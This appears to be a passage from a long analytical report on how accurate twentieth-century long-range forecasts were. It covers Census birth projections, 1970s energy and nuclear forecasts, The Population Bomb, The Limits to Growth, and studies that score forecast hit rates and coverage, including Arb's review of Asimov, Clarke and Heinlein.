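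Ascher used the term *assumption drag* for relying on a core assumption after the data have contradicted it. The Census forecasts are a clear case. In 1963 the Bureau could already see that birth rates had been falling for several years, and by 1972 they had been well below their peak for a decade. Even so, its 1970 and 1972 forecasts overestimated births by about 9% and 11% in their first year. According to the review, poor starting data caused these early errors, so drag may not be the whole explanation. In 1974 the Bureau finally adopted a single middle forecast of 2.1 children per woman. It lowered the figure to 1.9 in 1982 and 1.8 in 1986, but births rose in the 1980s and those forecasts were too low.

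Assumption drag is easier to see afterwards than to avoid at the time, because a turning point at first looks like a temporary fluctuation. Demographers who dismissed the 1946 rise in births as temporary were wrong, but a forecaster who revised the long-term outlook after every unusual year would often be wrong too. Light (1985), in *Social Security and the Politics of Assumptions*, found assumption drag in forecasts for the US public pension system and listed it as one of four causes of error, along with social and economic conditions, technique and politics.

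The Bureau's later record supports Ascher's view of methods. The Bureau changed how it forecast births several times and its forecasts became more accurate, but the review found no clear link between the changes and the improvement. Birth rates had become stable, so almost any reasonable assumption would have produced an accurate forecast.

### American energy use in 2000

Energy forecasts made in the 1970s often ended in 2000, and *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared them with the outcome. The unit is the exajoule (EJ), roughly the energy in 24 million tonnes of oil.

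| Forecast of US energy use in 2000 | Year made | EJ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection | 1963 | 141 | 37% too high |
| Department of the Interior | 1972 | 201 | 95% too high |
| Department of the Interior, revised | 1975 | 172 | 67% too high |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | 63% too high |
| Actual use | | 103 | |

A government review collected dozens of energy forecasts from the 1970s, and actual use was at the very bottom of their range. The 1972 forecast, the last official one before the Arab oil embargo of 1973, assumed that energy use would grow by 3.6% a year, about the rate of the previous two decades. At that rate, use would be 2.7 times as high after 28 years. Actual growth was a little over 1% a year, which made use less than 1.4 times as high.

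The forecasters had relied on a close relationship between energy use and economic output that had lasted for decades. This relationship broke down after the oil price rises of 1973 and 1979. Economic growth slowed, and better engines, insulation and efficiency standards let people do the same things with less energy. Between 1973 and 2000 the American economy more than doubled while its energy use rose by about 30%.

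Forecasters could get prices right and still overestimate energy use. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson assumed an oil price of about $25 a barrel and an electricity price of about six cents per kilowatt-hour, both close to the actual prices in 2000, but their forecast of energy use was more than 60% too high. Models of this type match actual energy use only when given prices several times higher than the real ones. This is probably because they left out the technical improvements that expensive energy encourages, many of which, such as home insulation, remain after prices fall.

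A forecast can also reach the right total through errors that offset each other. The 1963 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, was about right for 1980 only because it underestimated growth in the 1960s and overestimated it in the 1970s. Two decades later its lead author, Hans Landsberg, wrote that "one is a captive of the time of writing or calculating".

Forecasts of nuclear power combined several optimistic assumptions. The engineer Chauncey Starr observed that the share of American energy used to make electricity had been growing by 2.6% a year, and projected that it would reach about 50% by 2000, but it reached only 33%. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, expected rapid growth in electricity demand, cheaper reactors and a rising nuclear share. Such errors multiply, so a forecast that overestimated both total demand and the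 nuclear share threefold would overestimate nuclear power ninefold. By the early 1970s the Commission expected the country to have about a thousand reactors in 2000, but it had 104 that year. Growth in demand slowed after 1973, reactors did not become cheaper, and orders for new ones had stopped by the 1980s.

Von Kármán's Air Force study may have helped make its own forecasts come true. According to Craig and colleagues, the Commission intended its 1962 forecast to sell nuclear plants, and its optimism led utilities to subsidise early orders. However, the Commission's influence could not make the reactors cheap.

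Amory Lovins, a physicist who argued in 1976 for a "soft path" of efficiency and renewable energy, estimated total energy use in 2000 almost exactly. He was trying to show that low energy use was feasible, and he got much else wrong. He had energy use falling by 2000, when it was rising, and expected far more renewable energy than there was and no nuclear power. Experts' opinions of a study's quality would have given a planner little help in choosing between studies. In a survey of nearly 200 energy experts published in 1983, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's analysis an E, the lowest grade, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A−.

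Expensive models did not settle such disagreements. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria spent several years and millions of dollars studying future energy supply. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar there, reproduced the study's results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of its main input assumptions. This strongly supports Ascher's finding, since the conclusions were already contained in the assumptions.

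### "The Population Bomb"

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He expected hundreds of millions of people to starve to death in the 1970s despite any crash programmes. World population grew from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 6 billion around 2000, but famines in the 1970s killed a few million people.

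*What we got wrong*, a review of failed predictions by the EU Institute for Security Studies, argues that Ehrlich projected population and its need for food but left out changes in human behaviour. Farmers in India had begun planting high-yield wheat in the mid-1960s, and the country's wheat harvest roughly doubled by the early 1970s. The average number of children per woman worldwide also fell, from about five in 1968 to fewer than three by 2000.

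*Replacement Fertility* (2024) traces such forecasts to the fear that only government coercion would bring births down to the level at which a population stops growing. China and India did use coercion, but births also fell steeply in countries that did not, such as Brazil. The paper also cautions that the failure of these predictions does not disprove today's warnings of population decline.

A warning can sometimes prevent the disaster it describes, as Craig and colleagues point out about forecasts in general, but this is a weak defence of Ehrlich. India had imported large quantities of the new wheat seed in 1966, two years before his book appeared, so the book did not bring about the harvests. Ehrlich had also said that mass starvation would come whatever anyone did, so the success of a crash programme counts against his forecast.

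His defenders have a stronger argument when they say that the escape was not guaranteed. Norman Borlaug, the agronomist who bred the wheat, said when he received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 that it had only given the world a breathing space. Even without a great famine, hunger and the diseases it worsens kept killing millions of people a year.

The economist Julian Simon, Ehrlich's best-known opponent, argued that people respond to scarcity by finding new supplies and cheaper substitutes. In 1980 he bet Ehrlich that five metals would cost less in 1990, adjusted for inflation. All five did, and Ehrlich paid. The bet is weaker evidence for Simon's argument than its fame suggests, because metal prices swing widely and Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods.

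### "The Limits to Growth"

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a more careful work than Ehrlich's. Donella Meadows and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an association of business people, officials and scientists. Their computer model, World3, simulates how population, industrial capital, remaining resources and other quantities grow, shrink and affect one another.

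The book's "standard run" assumed no major change in policy. In that run, industry grows and uses up resources, so more and more investment has to go into extracting what remains. Eventually too little investment is left to replace worn-out machinery, and industrial output falls. Farms then lose the fertiliser and equipment they depend on, food runs short and population declines. When the team doubled the supply of resources, growth lasted longer and pollution caused the collapse instead.

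The book also calculated how long known reserves of each resource would last. If a reserve would last *s* years at the present rate of use, and use grows at a rate *g*, the reserve runs out after ln(1 + *gs*)/*g* years. Known oil reserves equalled 31 years of use, and use was growing by 3.9% a year, so the oil would last about 20 years. Reserves five times as large would last only 50 years, because growth in use would consume most of the gain.

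Critics often quote the book's 20-year figure as a failed prediction and ignore its 50-year figure. Still, the calculation treats reserves as a fixed stock. Between 1970 and 2000, the world burned more oil than it had in known reserves in 1970, yet known reserves grew because oil companies kept exploring and learned to extract oil they had previously excluded as too difficult or expensive.

Critics led by Sam Cole at the University of Sussex raised the same objection to World3. They said that it assumed a fixed stock of economically available resources and diminishing returns from technology, and that neither assumption matched history. Craig and colleagues report that the model no longer tended to collapse when analysts added innovation and substitution. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, faults the early Club of Rome models for assuming that nobody would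 respond to much greater pollution or depletion. EUISS adds that the model used world totals and averages, which hid vast differences between countries.

The book's defenders reply that it described what would happen if trends continued, in order to persuade people to change them. World3 did include some responses, such as families having fewer children as they become richer, and several runs assume better technology or pollution control. The main concern was that people might respond too late to stop the damage. Defenders also complain, with reason, that critics invent deadlines. EUISS quotes the book as predicting a decline before 2010, but the 1972 text gives no such date. It says that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years.

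Several researchers have since compared the scenarios with data. In 2008 Graham Turner, of Australia's national research agency, found that thirty years of data matched the standard run better than the runs with advanced technology or deliberate stabilisation. Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with scenarios from a later version of the model and found that two fitted best, one with doubled resources and the other with rapid technical progress. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit recent data. The recalibrated model still produced growth followed by collapse, with most peaks somewhat higher and a few years later.

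These checks refute the claim that events had already disproved the book by 2000, because the standard run showed growth until the early twenty-first century. They are much weaker evidence that a collapse is coming. Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios look alike until about 2020 and then diverge, one into a steep collapse caused by pollution and the other into a much milder decline. The recalibration cannot settle the matter either, because it changed the numbers in the model but kept the structure that critics had objected to.

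### Forecasts that allowed for a response

The Census Bureau, the energy forecasters and Ehrlich all made the mistake of extending one quantity into the future while assuming that the behaviour affecting it would stay the same. World3 is a partial exception because it included some behavioural responses, though its critics thought they were too few and too weak.

Two energy exercises did better because they were based on what people would do. In one, a team under Pierre Wack at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell wrote scenarios before the 1973 embargo in which a few oil-producing countries, above all Saudi Arabia, used their growing market power. Craig and colleagues credit the exercise with helping Shell respond more readily to the embargo, although Wack's team could not have known when, or even whether, it would happen. Kahn had introduced scenarios as a forecasting tool, but his own left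 out an oil shock. Shell used much the same technique but framed its scenarios differently, and as an oil company it had good reason to watch the exporters.

By counting appliances, the California Energy Commission correctly expected the state's electricity use to grow more slowly. Nearly every household in the Sacramento valley had air conditioning by the late 1970s, so the Commission reasoned that demand from air conditioning could not keep growing as it had. The Commission's success qualifies Ascher's finding a little, because some methods make a bad assumption easier to notice. An analyst who has to say which machines will use the electricity is less likely to extend a curve like Starr's for another thirty years.

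Forecasters can also overestimate how much societies will respond to scarcity. In his 2005 paper, Ascher describes economic models in which societies always adjust to scarcity at the lowest cost. He objects that real policies are slow to change and that officials have interests of their own. Boats off Newfoundland, for example, kept catching more cod than the stock could replace until it collapsed, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992. Simon's argument works best where scarcity raises a price and someone can profit by supplying more or finding a substitute. But a higher price for cod gave crews a reason to catch the remaining fish, and no one could profit by leaving them in the sea to breed.

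## What studies scoring hundreds of old forecasts found

Several researchers have each collected forecasts from many documents and scored them by a single rule. For forecasts looking more than ten years ahead, they report hit rates from 14% to 76%. Some of the forecasters were probably better than others, but much of the gap comes from which documents the researchers chose and what they counted as a success.

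### Sixteen documents, one rule

For the largest of these studies, Open Philanthropy picked 17 documents for their rigour and relevance. Mullins dropped one, a UN report on sustainable development, because it only cited other people's forecasts. The other 16 appeared between 1964 and 2000. Her team counted a forecast as successful if it missed the event's actual date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of years, the event had to happen within it.

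Of the 435 forecasts that the team could check, 152 succeeded, or 35%. With the 326 it could not check included, the success rate could be anywhere from 20%, if all of those failed, to 63%, if all of them succeeded. The table gives the documents with the most checked forecasts.

| Document | Checked | Successful | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, *Outlook for Space* | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| UN, urban and rural population to 2000 | 40 | 17 | 43% |
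| NASA, *A Forecast of Space Technology 1980–2000* | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| UN, the world economy to 2000 | 38 | 15 | 39% |
| Kahn and Wiener, *The Year 2000* | 32 | 12 | 38% |
| *The Global 2000 Report to the President* | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| OECD, *Facing the Future* | 76 | 19 | 25% |
| RAND poll of 1964 | 61 | 11 | 18% |

The study gives success rates of 16% for the RAND poll and 7% for the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but its counts of 11 successes out of 61 and 4 out of 15 work out to 18% and 27%. The percentages are probably wrong, since all the counts add up to the 152 successes given elsewhere in the study.

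The rule made it hard for the RAND poll to score well. Panelists gave an event only even odds of happening by its median date, and the date by which they were 90% confident was typically 1.8 times as far away. If they spread their odds fairly evenly over the years, they gave the event only about a one-in-three chance of falling within 30% of the distance to the median date on either side, so a perfectly calibrated panel would have scored about 33%. The poll's 18% was still well below that. A strict reader could have excluded every RAND median, because Mullins's rules exclude statements with a probability between 40% and 60% as too uncertain to be forecasts.

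Some RAND forecasts failed because the event happened earlier than predicted. The weapons panel expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, but the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942.

### Methods and subjects

Mullins concluded that forecasts based on trends are more accurate than forecasts based on expert opinion. Forecasts that extended measured data succeeded 48% of the time, and those that described trends in words succeeded 41% of the time. The success rate was 38% for computer models, 30% for scenarios and 16% for expert opinion.

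These figures reflect differences between documents at least as much as differences between methods. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts in that comparison came from the RAND poll, and all the verbal trend forecasts came from one NASA report. The three documents that extended measured data had hit rates of 68%, 43% and 20%. Hit rates varied so much within this one method that the choice of method cannot explain much, which fits Ascher's finding that core assumptions matter more.

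Hit rates differed little between most subjects. They were 41% for population, 40% for natural resources, 37% for technology and about 30% for energy and the environment. Only the economy was much lower, at 19%. But more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, so it is unclear from the study whether economies are unusually hard to predict or those scenarios were poor.

Another of the study's findings, that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, is weaker than it looks. The team could calculate an error in years only for events that eventually happened, and its figures cover 236 forecasts. Nearly 190 others had no date of occurrence, often because the event never took place, so the average error leaves them out. This makes RAND's experts look too cautious. The events that did occur came an average of six years before the predicted date, partly because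 the panels had listed things that already existed.

Mullins also concluded that every method beat a random guess, but her test could not show this. She estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, and tested only whether each method did significantly worse than that. Expert opinion passed with a 17% success rate, after the team had removed some extreme failures. In an appendix that includes those failures, experts succeeded nine times out of 61, which is significantly worse than guessing. Computer models and measured trends did clearly beat 21%.

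### Whether accuracy falls with distance

Two studies disagree on whether technology forecasts get worse the further ahead they look. Fye and colleagues (2013) found that they do. According to Kott and Perconti, about 38% of the forecasts in that study succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at eleven years or more. Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, used the same 30% rule in her 2018 study and found little difference, with hit rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at eleven to twenty, and 36% beyond that.

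The findings conflict less than they appear to, because Mullins had no forecasts with horizons under ten years and so could not have detected a fall in accuracy between year five and year fifteen. But that does not explain why forecasts of eleven years or more were so much more accurate in her sample than in Fye's.

Subject matter does not directly explain the difference either, because Mullins's technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, well above Fye's 14%. The choice of documents is a better explanation. Open Philanthropy had selected them for rigour, and the two NASA reports alone supplied 65 checked forecasts, of which 34 succeeded. NASA also paid for much of the technology it was forecasting, as the Air Force had after von Kármán's study. If all 65 count as technology forecasts, the success rate for the rest of that category was only 21% (13 of 63).

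The 30% rule also makes the decline look smaller, because it allows a ten-year forecast a window of seven years but a thirty-year forecast a window of nineteen. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% at thirty. The ten-year forecasts therefore did nearly three times as well as chance, while those for more than twenty years, at 36%, did little better than chance. Her model of a guess is crude, since it spreads events evenly over 59 years, but it still undermines the claim that how far ahead a forecast looked made no difference. By the same calculation, a guess at fifteen years would succeed 17% of the time, so Fye's long-range forecasts may have been no better than guesses.

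In both studies, the short and long forecasts were made by different people and covered different things. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same people the same questions for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Accuracy fell faster for border changes than for the spread of nuclear weapons. In Tetlock's earlier research on political and economic questions, which Luu quotes, experts' accuracy declined toward chance about five years out. The later study deliberately chose things that change slowly. How far ahead people can forecast accurately seems to depend on the subject, and a single figure for "long-range" accuracy averages over very different cases.

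### Army technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti report the highest accuracy of any of these studies. They searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 about warfare in 2020, and kept five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by a defence analyst, the findings of a US Army project, and a war novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the 81 statements taken from them, each scoring only those in their own field. The scale ran from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76.

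Before scoring the forecasts, Kott and Perconti left out publications with few technical details or no clear date. They excluded material in the five sources on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, strategy, and anything purely naval or airborne. They also excluded statements too vague to judge and technologies too sensitive to assess from open literature. Finally, they removed the forecasters' caveats. If a writer had said that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in research, they scored the statement as a prediction that it would be available.

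Dropping vague statements and sensitive technologies made the scoring more reliable, though nobody knows how it changed the average score. Dropping the caveats probably lowered the average, because cautious remarks became firm predictions. Some of the statements also contradict each other, so a perfect score was impossible. For instance, one source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected no such guns on any ground or air platform.

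The standard for success was lenient. A technology counted if, by 2020, someone in any developed country had tested a complete working system, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti had a good reason for this. Armies often buy new weapons only when a war makes them necessary, and the two researchers wanted to judge the forecast of the technology separately from the politics. But under this standard, a forecast could count as a success because of a single working prototype, even if the weapon never changed how armies fight.

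The test also did not penalize forecasts that gave too late a date. RAND's forecast of a personal rocket weapon would pass because soldiers had such weapons by 1984, but Mullins's rule counts it as a miss of about 42 years. The 0.76 and Mullins's 35% therefore do not show that army forecasters were twice as good as the others.

Comparisons within the study are more reliable, because the same judges applied the same standard throughout. Forecasts about sensing, computing, communication and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Sensing scored 0.95, while weapons fired at visible targets scored 0.50. The overall difference is unlikely to be chance, and it matches what Albright's panel found in "The Year 2000". Kott and Perconti say the reasons are far from obvious. One possibility is that information systems can use chips and software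 developed for civilian markets, whereas an electromagnetic gun needs its own breakthroughs in materials and power supply.

### Three science fiction writers

The forecasters in these studies were mostly institutions. Karnofsky wanted to know how well thoughtful individuals do, so he commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the predictions in the non-fiction of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. He was interested because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that nobody can foresee such things.

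Arb collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and extracted every prediction it could find that was relevant to technology. It marked each one right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss", and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. The table shows Karnofsky's published results for horizons of thirty years or more. He excluded the ambiguous cases from his percentages, and the last column counts them as misses.

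| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Ambiguous counted as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 37% |

Karnofsky called the overall record "fine". He was most impressed by Asimov, who got 10 right and 11 wrong among the difficult predictions. Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, but many of his predictions concerned details of rocketry. Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. The treatment of ambiguous cases matters most in the smallest group, the difficult technical predictions with a definite date. Asimov got 5 of these right and 1 wrong, and 4 were ambiguous, so his accuracy is 83% if the ambiguous ones are excluded and 50% if they are counted as wrong.

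### Luu's objections

Luu scored a different set of people and reached a much harsher verdict. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several other people's predictions were too vague to score. Luu graded predictions as written, counting near misses as wrong, and left out statements that no event could contradict.

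The gap between 44% and 7% reflects differences in the forecasters as well as the scoring rules, because almost nobody appears in both sets. Kurzweil predicted dramatic changes within ten or twenty years, such as virtual reality displayed in ordinary glasses by 2010, whereas Heinlein's successes included the prediction that nobody would travel through time.

Luu also disputed some of Arb's individual scores. Arb rated as "unambiguously right" a passage asking whether computers might make professional sport too predictable, and a forecast that the effects of pollution would become more apparent and that people would try harder to deal with them. Luu would have scored neither, because the first consists of questions and the second only extends an existing trend.

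One of Heinlein's predictions shows how much a score can depend on the grading rule. In 1949 he wrote that by 2000 a "giant radar net", run across the continent by an electronic brain, would control all aircraft. By 2000 radar covered most of North America, computers tracked the flights and autopilots did much of the flying, but human controllers still gave pilots their instructions. Arb first marked the prediction right, then changed the mark to ambiguous after a reader objected, which removes the prediction from Karnofsky's percentage. Under Luu's rule it is wrong, because no computer controlled all aircraft. In 1980 Heinlein himself wrote that a fully automatic system still ought to be built, which supports the strict reading.

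One such decision hardly changes a writer's score, but making the same choice in all 69 ambiguous cases lowers the three writers' score from 44% to 37%. Luu accepts that the three still score significantly higher than the futurists he graded himself, even when near misses count as misses. Removing the "right" marks he thought undeserved would lower their score further.

Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about Kurzweil, the only person whose record both discuss. Volunteers, mostly readers of LessWrong, had rated 105 of his predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). About 12% of all ratings were "true" and 52% were "false". Karnofsky called Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine. Luu pointed out that the volunteers had skipped many questions, which makes a total of all ratings meaningless. He averaged the ratings for each prediction instead and found that only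 three of the 105 rounded to "true".

Luu is right about the totals, but his averages are biased in the other direction. If four of five raters choose "true" and one chooses "false", the average is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Only 32 predictions count as false under the same rounding. The volunteers placed about two-thirds of the list between true and false, so neither 3% nor 12% summarizes the results well.

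### What the hit rates can support

Strict grading can also be unfair. Gavin Leech, who runs Arb, says he often smirked at an old claim and then realised that it was "actually true under a different name". A grader who insists on the original wording will mark some of these claims wrong. Asimov, writing in 1964 about 2014, predicted that people would see the person they telephoned and could read documents on the same screen. Gizmodo suggests that whether readers count this as correct probably depends on whether they are fans. Video calls were common by 2014, although most calls were still voice only. Predicting video calls was less daring than it now looks, and less daring than predicting on-screen documents, because AT&T was demonstrating its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair that prompted Asimov's article.

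Karnofsky's main reply to sceptics is that people confuse overconfidence with an inability to predict. Past forecasters were often overconfident, but he thinks they could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right, and he repeatedly sees hit rates of 40–50%. He adds that the three writers were guessing casually, whereas recent AI forecasters have spent thousands of hours on evidence and stated their probabilities. Even if the AI forecasts are only as good as Asimov's, he thinks they deserve to be taken seriously.

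One objection is that the "Big Three" are not an ordinary sample, since science fiction that soon looks ridiculous is less likely to become a classic. Luu's more damaging objection is that the predictions were mostly vague, and Arb itself noted that almost none said a given technology would pass a given measure by a given year. Vague predictions come true more easily than precise ones, so the 44% hit rate is little evidence of how often precise ones would come true. Luu also argues that stating probabilities helps only if the forecaster understands the subject well enough to choose them.

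Luu's evidence for the value of deep knowledge is weak. His best example is the software engineer Steve Yegge, who scored 4.5 out of 9 on predictions about his own industry. Luu chose him from memory, and most of the predictions looked only five to ten years ahead. Wise found no link between specialist knowledge and accuracy in his larger sample of predictions from 1890 to 1940.

Arb's project took about eight weeks of work, which limits how many people anyone can score this way. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested whether language models could do part of it. He gave one of Asimov's newspaper articles to two OpenAI models, since replaced by newer ones. Across runs, GPT-4o found 6 to 17 predictions in the article, and o1 found 12 to 17. In the run he reports, the model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those the same score as Arb. It missed two about birth rates,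 perhaps because it did not class them as technology, and two about space, which it had probably merged with others.

This test was small, and it was not an independent check on Arb's marking because Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the models' scores closer to Arb's. Even then, the models tended to mark more harshly. Newer models are probably more consistent, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a near miss. Most of the labour would also remain unless automation covered collecting the old texts, which took Arb five of its eight weeks.

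### Developments that nobody predicted

None of these studies started from a list of decisive developments, so omissions don't affect their scores. Scientific American observes that even Asimov did not see the internet coming, which is a fair comment on his 1964 article. Arb scored only the predictions he made, so this omission did not change his 44% score. But in a 1988 television interview, Asimov described home computers connected to enormous libraries, so a study of omissions would have to decide which of his texts to count.

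The economist Bryan Caplan's betting record shows that a forecaster can have a high hit rate and low coverage. According to Luu, Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by betting against people who made extreme claims. This takes good judgement, and his bets can help a planner decide which alarming predictions to discount. But as Luu notes, someone using this method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely, so a planner who relied only on Caplan's bets would get no early warning of one.

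A study of mental health care came slightly closer to measuring misses. According to Kott and Perconti, Parente and Anderson-Parente's research began in 1981 with 18 possible developments. Forecasters expected nine to happen by 2011 and nine not to. They were right about 13, or 72%, where coin flips would have averaged nine. Because the list included developments that the forecasters rejected, the results could show whether they had wrongly ruled something out, but not whether they had overlooked a development that wasn't on the list.

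## How often the decisive development was left out

None of the scoring studies measured coverage, but it can be roughly estimated from lists of important developments that other people compiled for other purposes. The estimate below covers the main surveys from 1937 to 1967. The coding relies on judgement, and another reader of the same texts would code some items differently.

### Choosing the developments

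The National Academy of Engineering (2000) published a list of the twentieth century's greatest engineering achievements. It asked professional societies to nominate up to ten achievements each. A committee then chose twenty of the 105 nominations according to how much each had improved the quality of life. Electrification came first, followed by the car, the aeroplane and clean water.

A suitable list of social changes is harder to find. A November 1999 poll in PollingReport's archive covered events such as the Depression, the launch of Sputnik and the assassination of President Kennedy, but nobody can expect a survey of trends to predict an assassination. Pew Research Center's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters* reports a 1999 poll on whether lasting changes had been for the better. The social changes it covered included the civil rights movement, women in the workplace, the growth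 of the suburbs, legal abortion, wider acceptance of divorce and widespread use of credit cards. The estimate uses these six and adds the gay rights movement from Pew's questions about the 1990s, but leaves out smaller changes of that decade, such as telemarketing, home schooling and rap music.

A development counts only if it was neither in ordinary use nor well under way when the survey appeared. This rule removes electrification and the car completely. It also removes civil rights and the suburbs, because the surveys tested on social change date from 1964 and 1967.

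The estimate includes each survey only under its stated subjects, so the 1937 report appears only under technology. The population and energy forecasts and von Kármán's study of air power are too narrow to include. *Toward the Year 2018* is left out because several of its main contributors had already written for the Commission on the Year 2000.

### The count

Two codes in a cell mean the case is doubtful. The first code is the strict reading and the second is the lenient one. A dash means the development was already in use or under way.

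| Technology | 1937 report | RAND poll, 1964 | Kahn and Wiener, 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | misjudged / foreseen | absent / misjudged | absent / misjudged |
| Television | foreseen | – | – |
| Computers | absent / misjudged | misjudged / foreseen | foreseen |
| Air conditioning | misjudged / foreseen | – | – |
| Interstate highways | absent / misjudged | – | – |
| Space exploration | absent | misjudged / foreseen | misjudged / foreseen |
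| Internet | absent | misjudged | misjudged / foreseen |
| Medical imaging | absent | absent | absent |
| Antibiotics and implants | absent | foreseen | foreseen |
| Lasers and fibre optics | absent | misjudged | foreseen |
| Nuclear power | absent | misjudged | misjudged / foreseen |
| High-performance materials | foreseen | foreseen | foreseen |

The 1937 report praised the electron tube but did not anticipate the transistor. It listed air conditioning but left open whether the technology would change southern cities. It described existing highways as too narrow but did not predict a national network of motorways. Many of the "absent" codes for this report are based on Townes's reading of it.

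The RAND panels expected artificial organs and light synthetic materials. They correctly predicted the Moon landing but were wrong about what would follow it. They thought of lasers mainly as weapons and of future nuclear power mainly as fusion.

Kahn and Wiener expected many uses for lasers, including cheap long-distance communication through "light pipes". Their article in Daedalus mentions artificial kidneys, and Fulford notes that they also expected widespread organ transplants. Their record on electronics is the most debatable. Kay says they did not anticipate miniaturisation, but they thought pocket telephones were possible, and those would need very small circuits.

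| Society | RAND poll, 1964 | Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | Commission's volume, 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the workplace | absent | absent | misjudged / foreseen |
| Credit cards | misjudged / foreseen | misjudged / foreseen | foreseen |
| Acceptance of divorce | absent | absent | misjudged |
| Legal abortion | absent | absent | absent |
| Gay rights | absent | absent | absent / misjudged |

The RAND panels expected electronic links between shops and banks, and Kay credits Kahn and Wiener with predicting "universal real time credit, audit and banking systems". Neither survey discussed how much people would borrow, but Kalven, the law professor who wrote about privacy for the Commission, expected consumer credit to keep growing.

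Margaret Mead's essay accounts for most of the Commission's other successes. She criticised Americans' reliance on a single mate, "with its implications of serial monogamy", and pointed to the growing number of homes with a mother and no father. But she described a future in which people lived in clusters of various sizes, and ordinary divorce and remarriage spread instead. She treated male homosexuality as a symptom of a failing family system. Yet in one of her possible futures people set up stable homes "within and across sex lines", so a lenient judge could code gay rights as misjudged rather than left out.

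Legal abortion is missing from the main forecasts of all three surveys, although all three discuss contraception. Kalven came close when he noticed that the Supreme Court had begun to use privacy as a legal standard in birth control cases, and wondered whether privacy might put some areas of life beyond the state's reach. In 1973 the Court based a right to abortion on privacy, a ruling it overturned in 2022.

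Adding up the cells gives these totals.

| | Absent | Misjudged | Foreseen | Coverage rate if the role must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, strict | 12 | 10 | 8 | 27% |
| Technology, lenient | 8 | 7 | 15 | 50% |
| Society, strict | 10 | 4 | 1 | 7% |
| Society, lenient | 9 | 2 | 4 | 27% |
| Both, strict | 22 | 14 | 9 | 20% |
| Both, lenient | 17 | 9 | 19 | 42% |

Of the 45 pairs of a survey and a development, between 38% and 49% were therefore cases where the survey left the development out altogether. If misjudged developments also count as misses, the share rises to between 58% and 80%. A development that three surveys missed counts three times.

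Some choices about which developments to count affect the totals more than whether the coding is strict or lenient. The 1937 report was mainly about the next few decades, so it is harsh to count the internet, medical scanners and lasers as omissions. Removing those three cells lowers the share left out to between 33% and 45%. Adding the oil shocks and the Soviet collapse, which neither RAND's panels nor Kahn and Wiener forecast, raises the original range to between 43% and 53%. But both are famous surprises, so including them biases the count against the forecasters.

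Broad headings make the surveys look better at anticipating developments than they were. If the Academy had listed the personal computer instead of computers in general, the RAND survey's code for that item would drop to "absent" or "misjudged."

In their new 1997 preface to the Daedalus volume, Daniel Bell and Stephen Graubard identified one startling failure in the Commission's work. Checked against Pew's list, the same volume missed three or four of five social changes. People who review their own forecasts start from what they remember discussing, whereas with an outside list they have to look for things that never came up.

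### Why "they all missed something" proves little

Every survey in the tables left out at least one decisive development, but surveys that caught most such developments could still produce that record. Suppose a survey has an independent 20% chance of missing each of ten decisive developments. It would catch eight on average, but it would miss at least one 89% of the time. There is a 57% chance that five independent surveys of that quality would each miss at least one.

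Even with a 10% chance of missing each development, a survey would miss at least one 65% of the time. With a 50% chance, it would almost certainly miss at least one. Since good and bad surveys alike usually miss something, a planner learns much more from the share of developments a survey missed than from the fact that it missed any.

There are also too few surveys to show that they nearly always fail. Suppose that a survey fails if it foresees fewer than half of the decisive developments, and that all five of the best-known surveys fail: the 1937 report, the RAND poll, "The Year 2000", the Commission's volume and "Toward the Year 2018". If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of five failures in a row is *p* to the fifth power, which is 5% when *p* is about 55%. Five failures would therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that such surveys fail at least 55% of the time.

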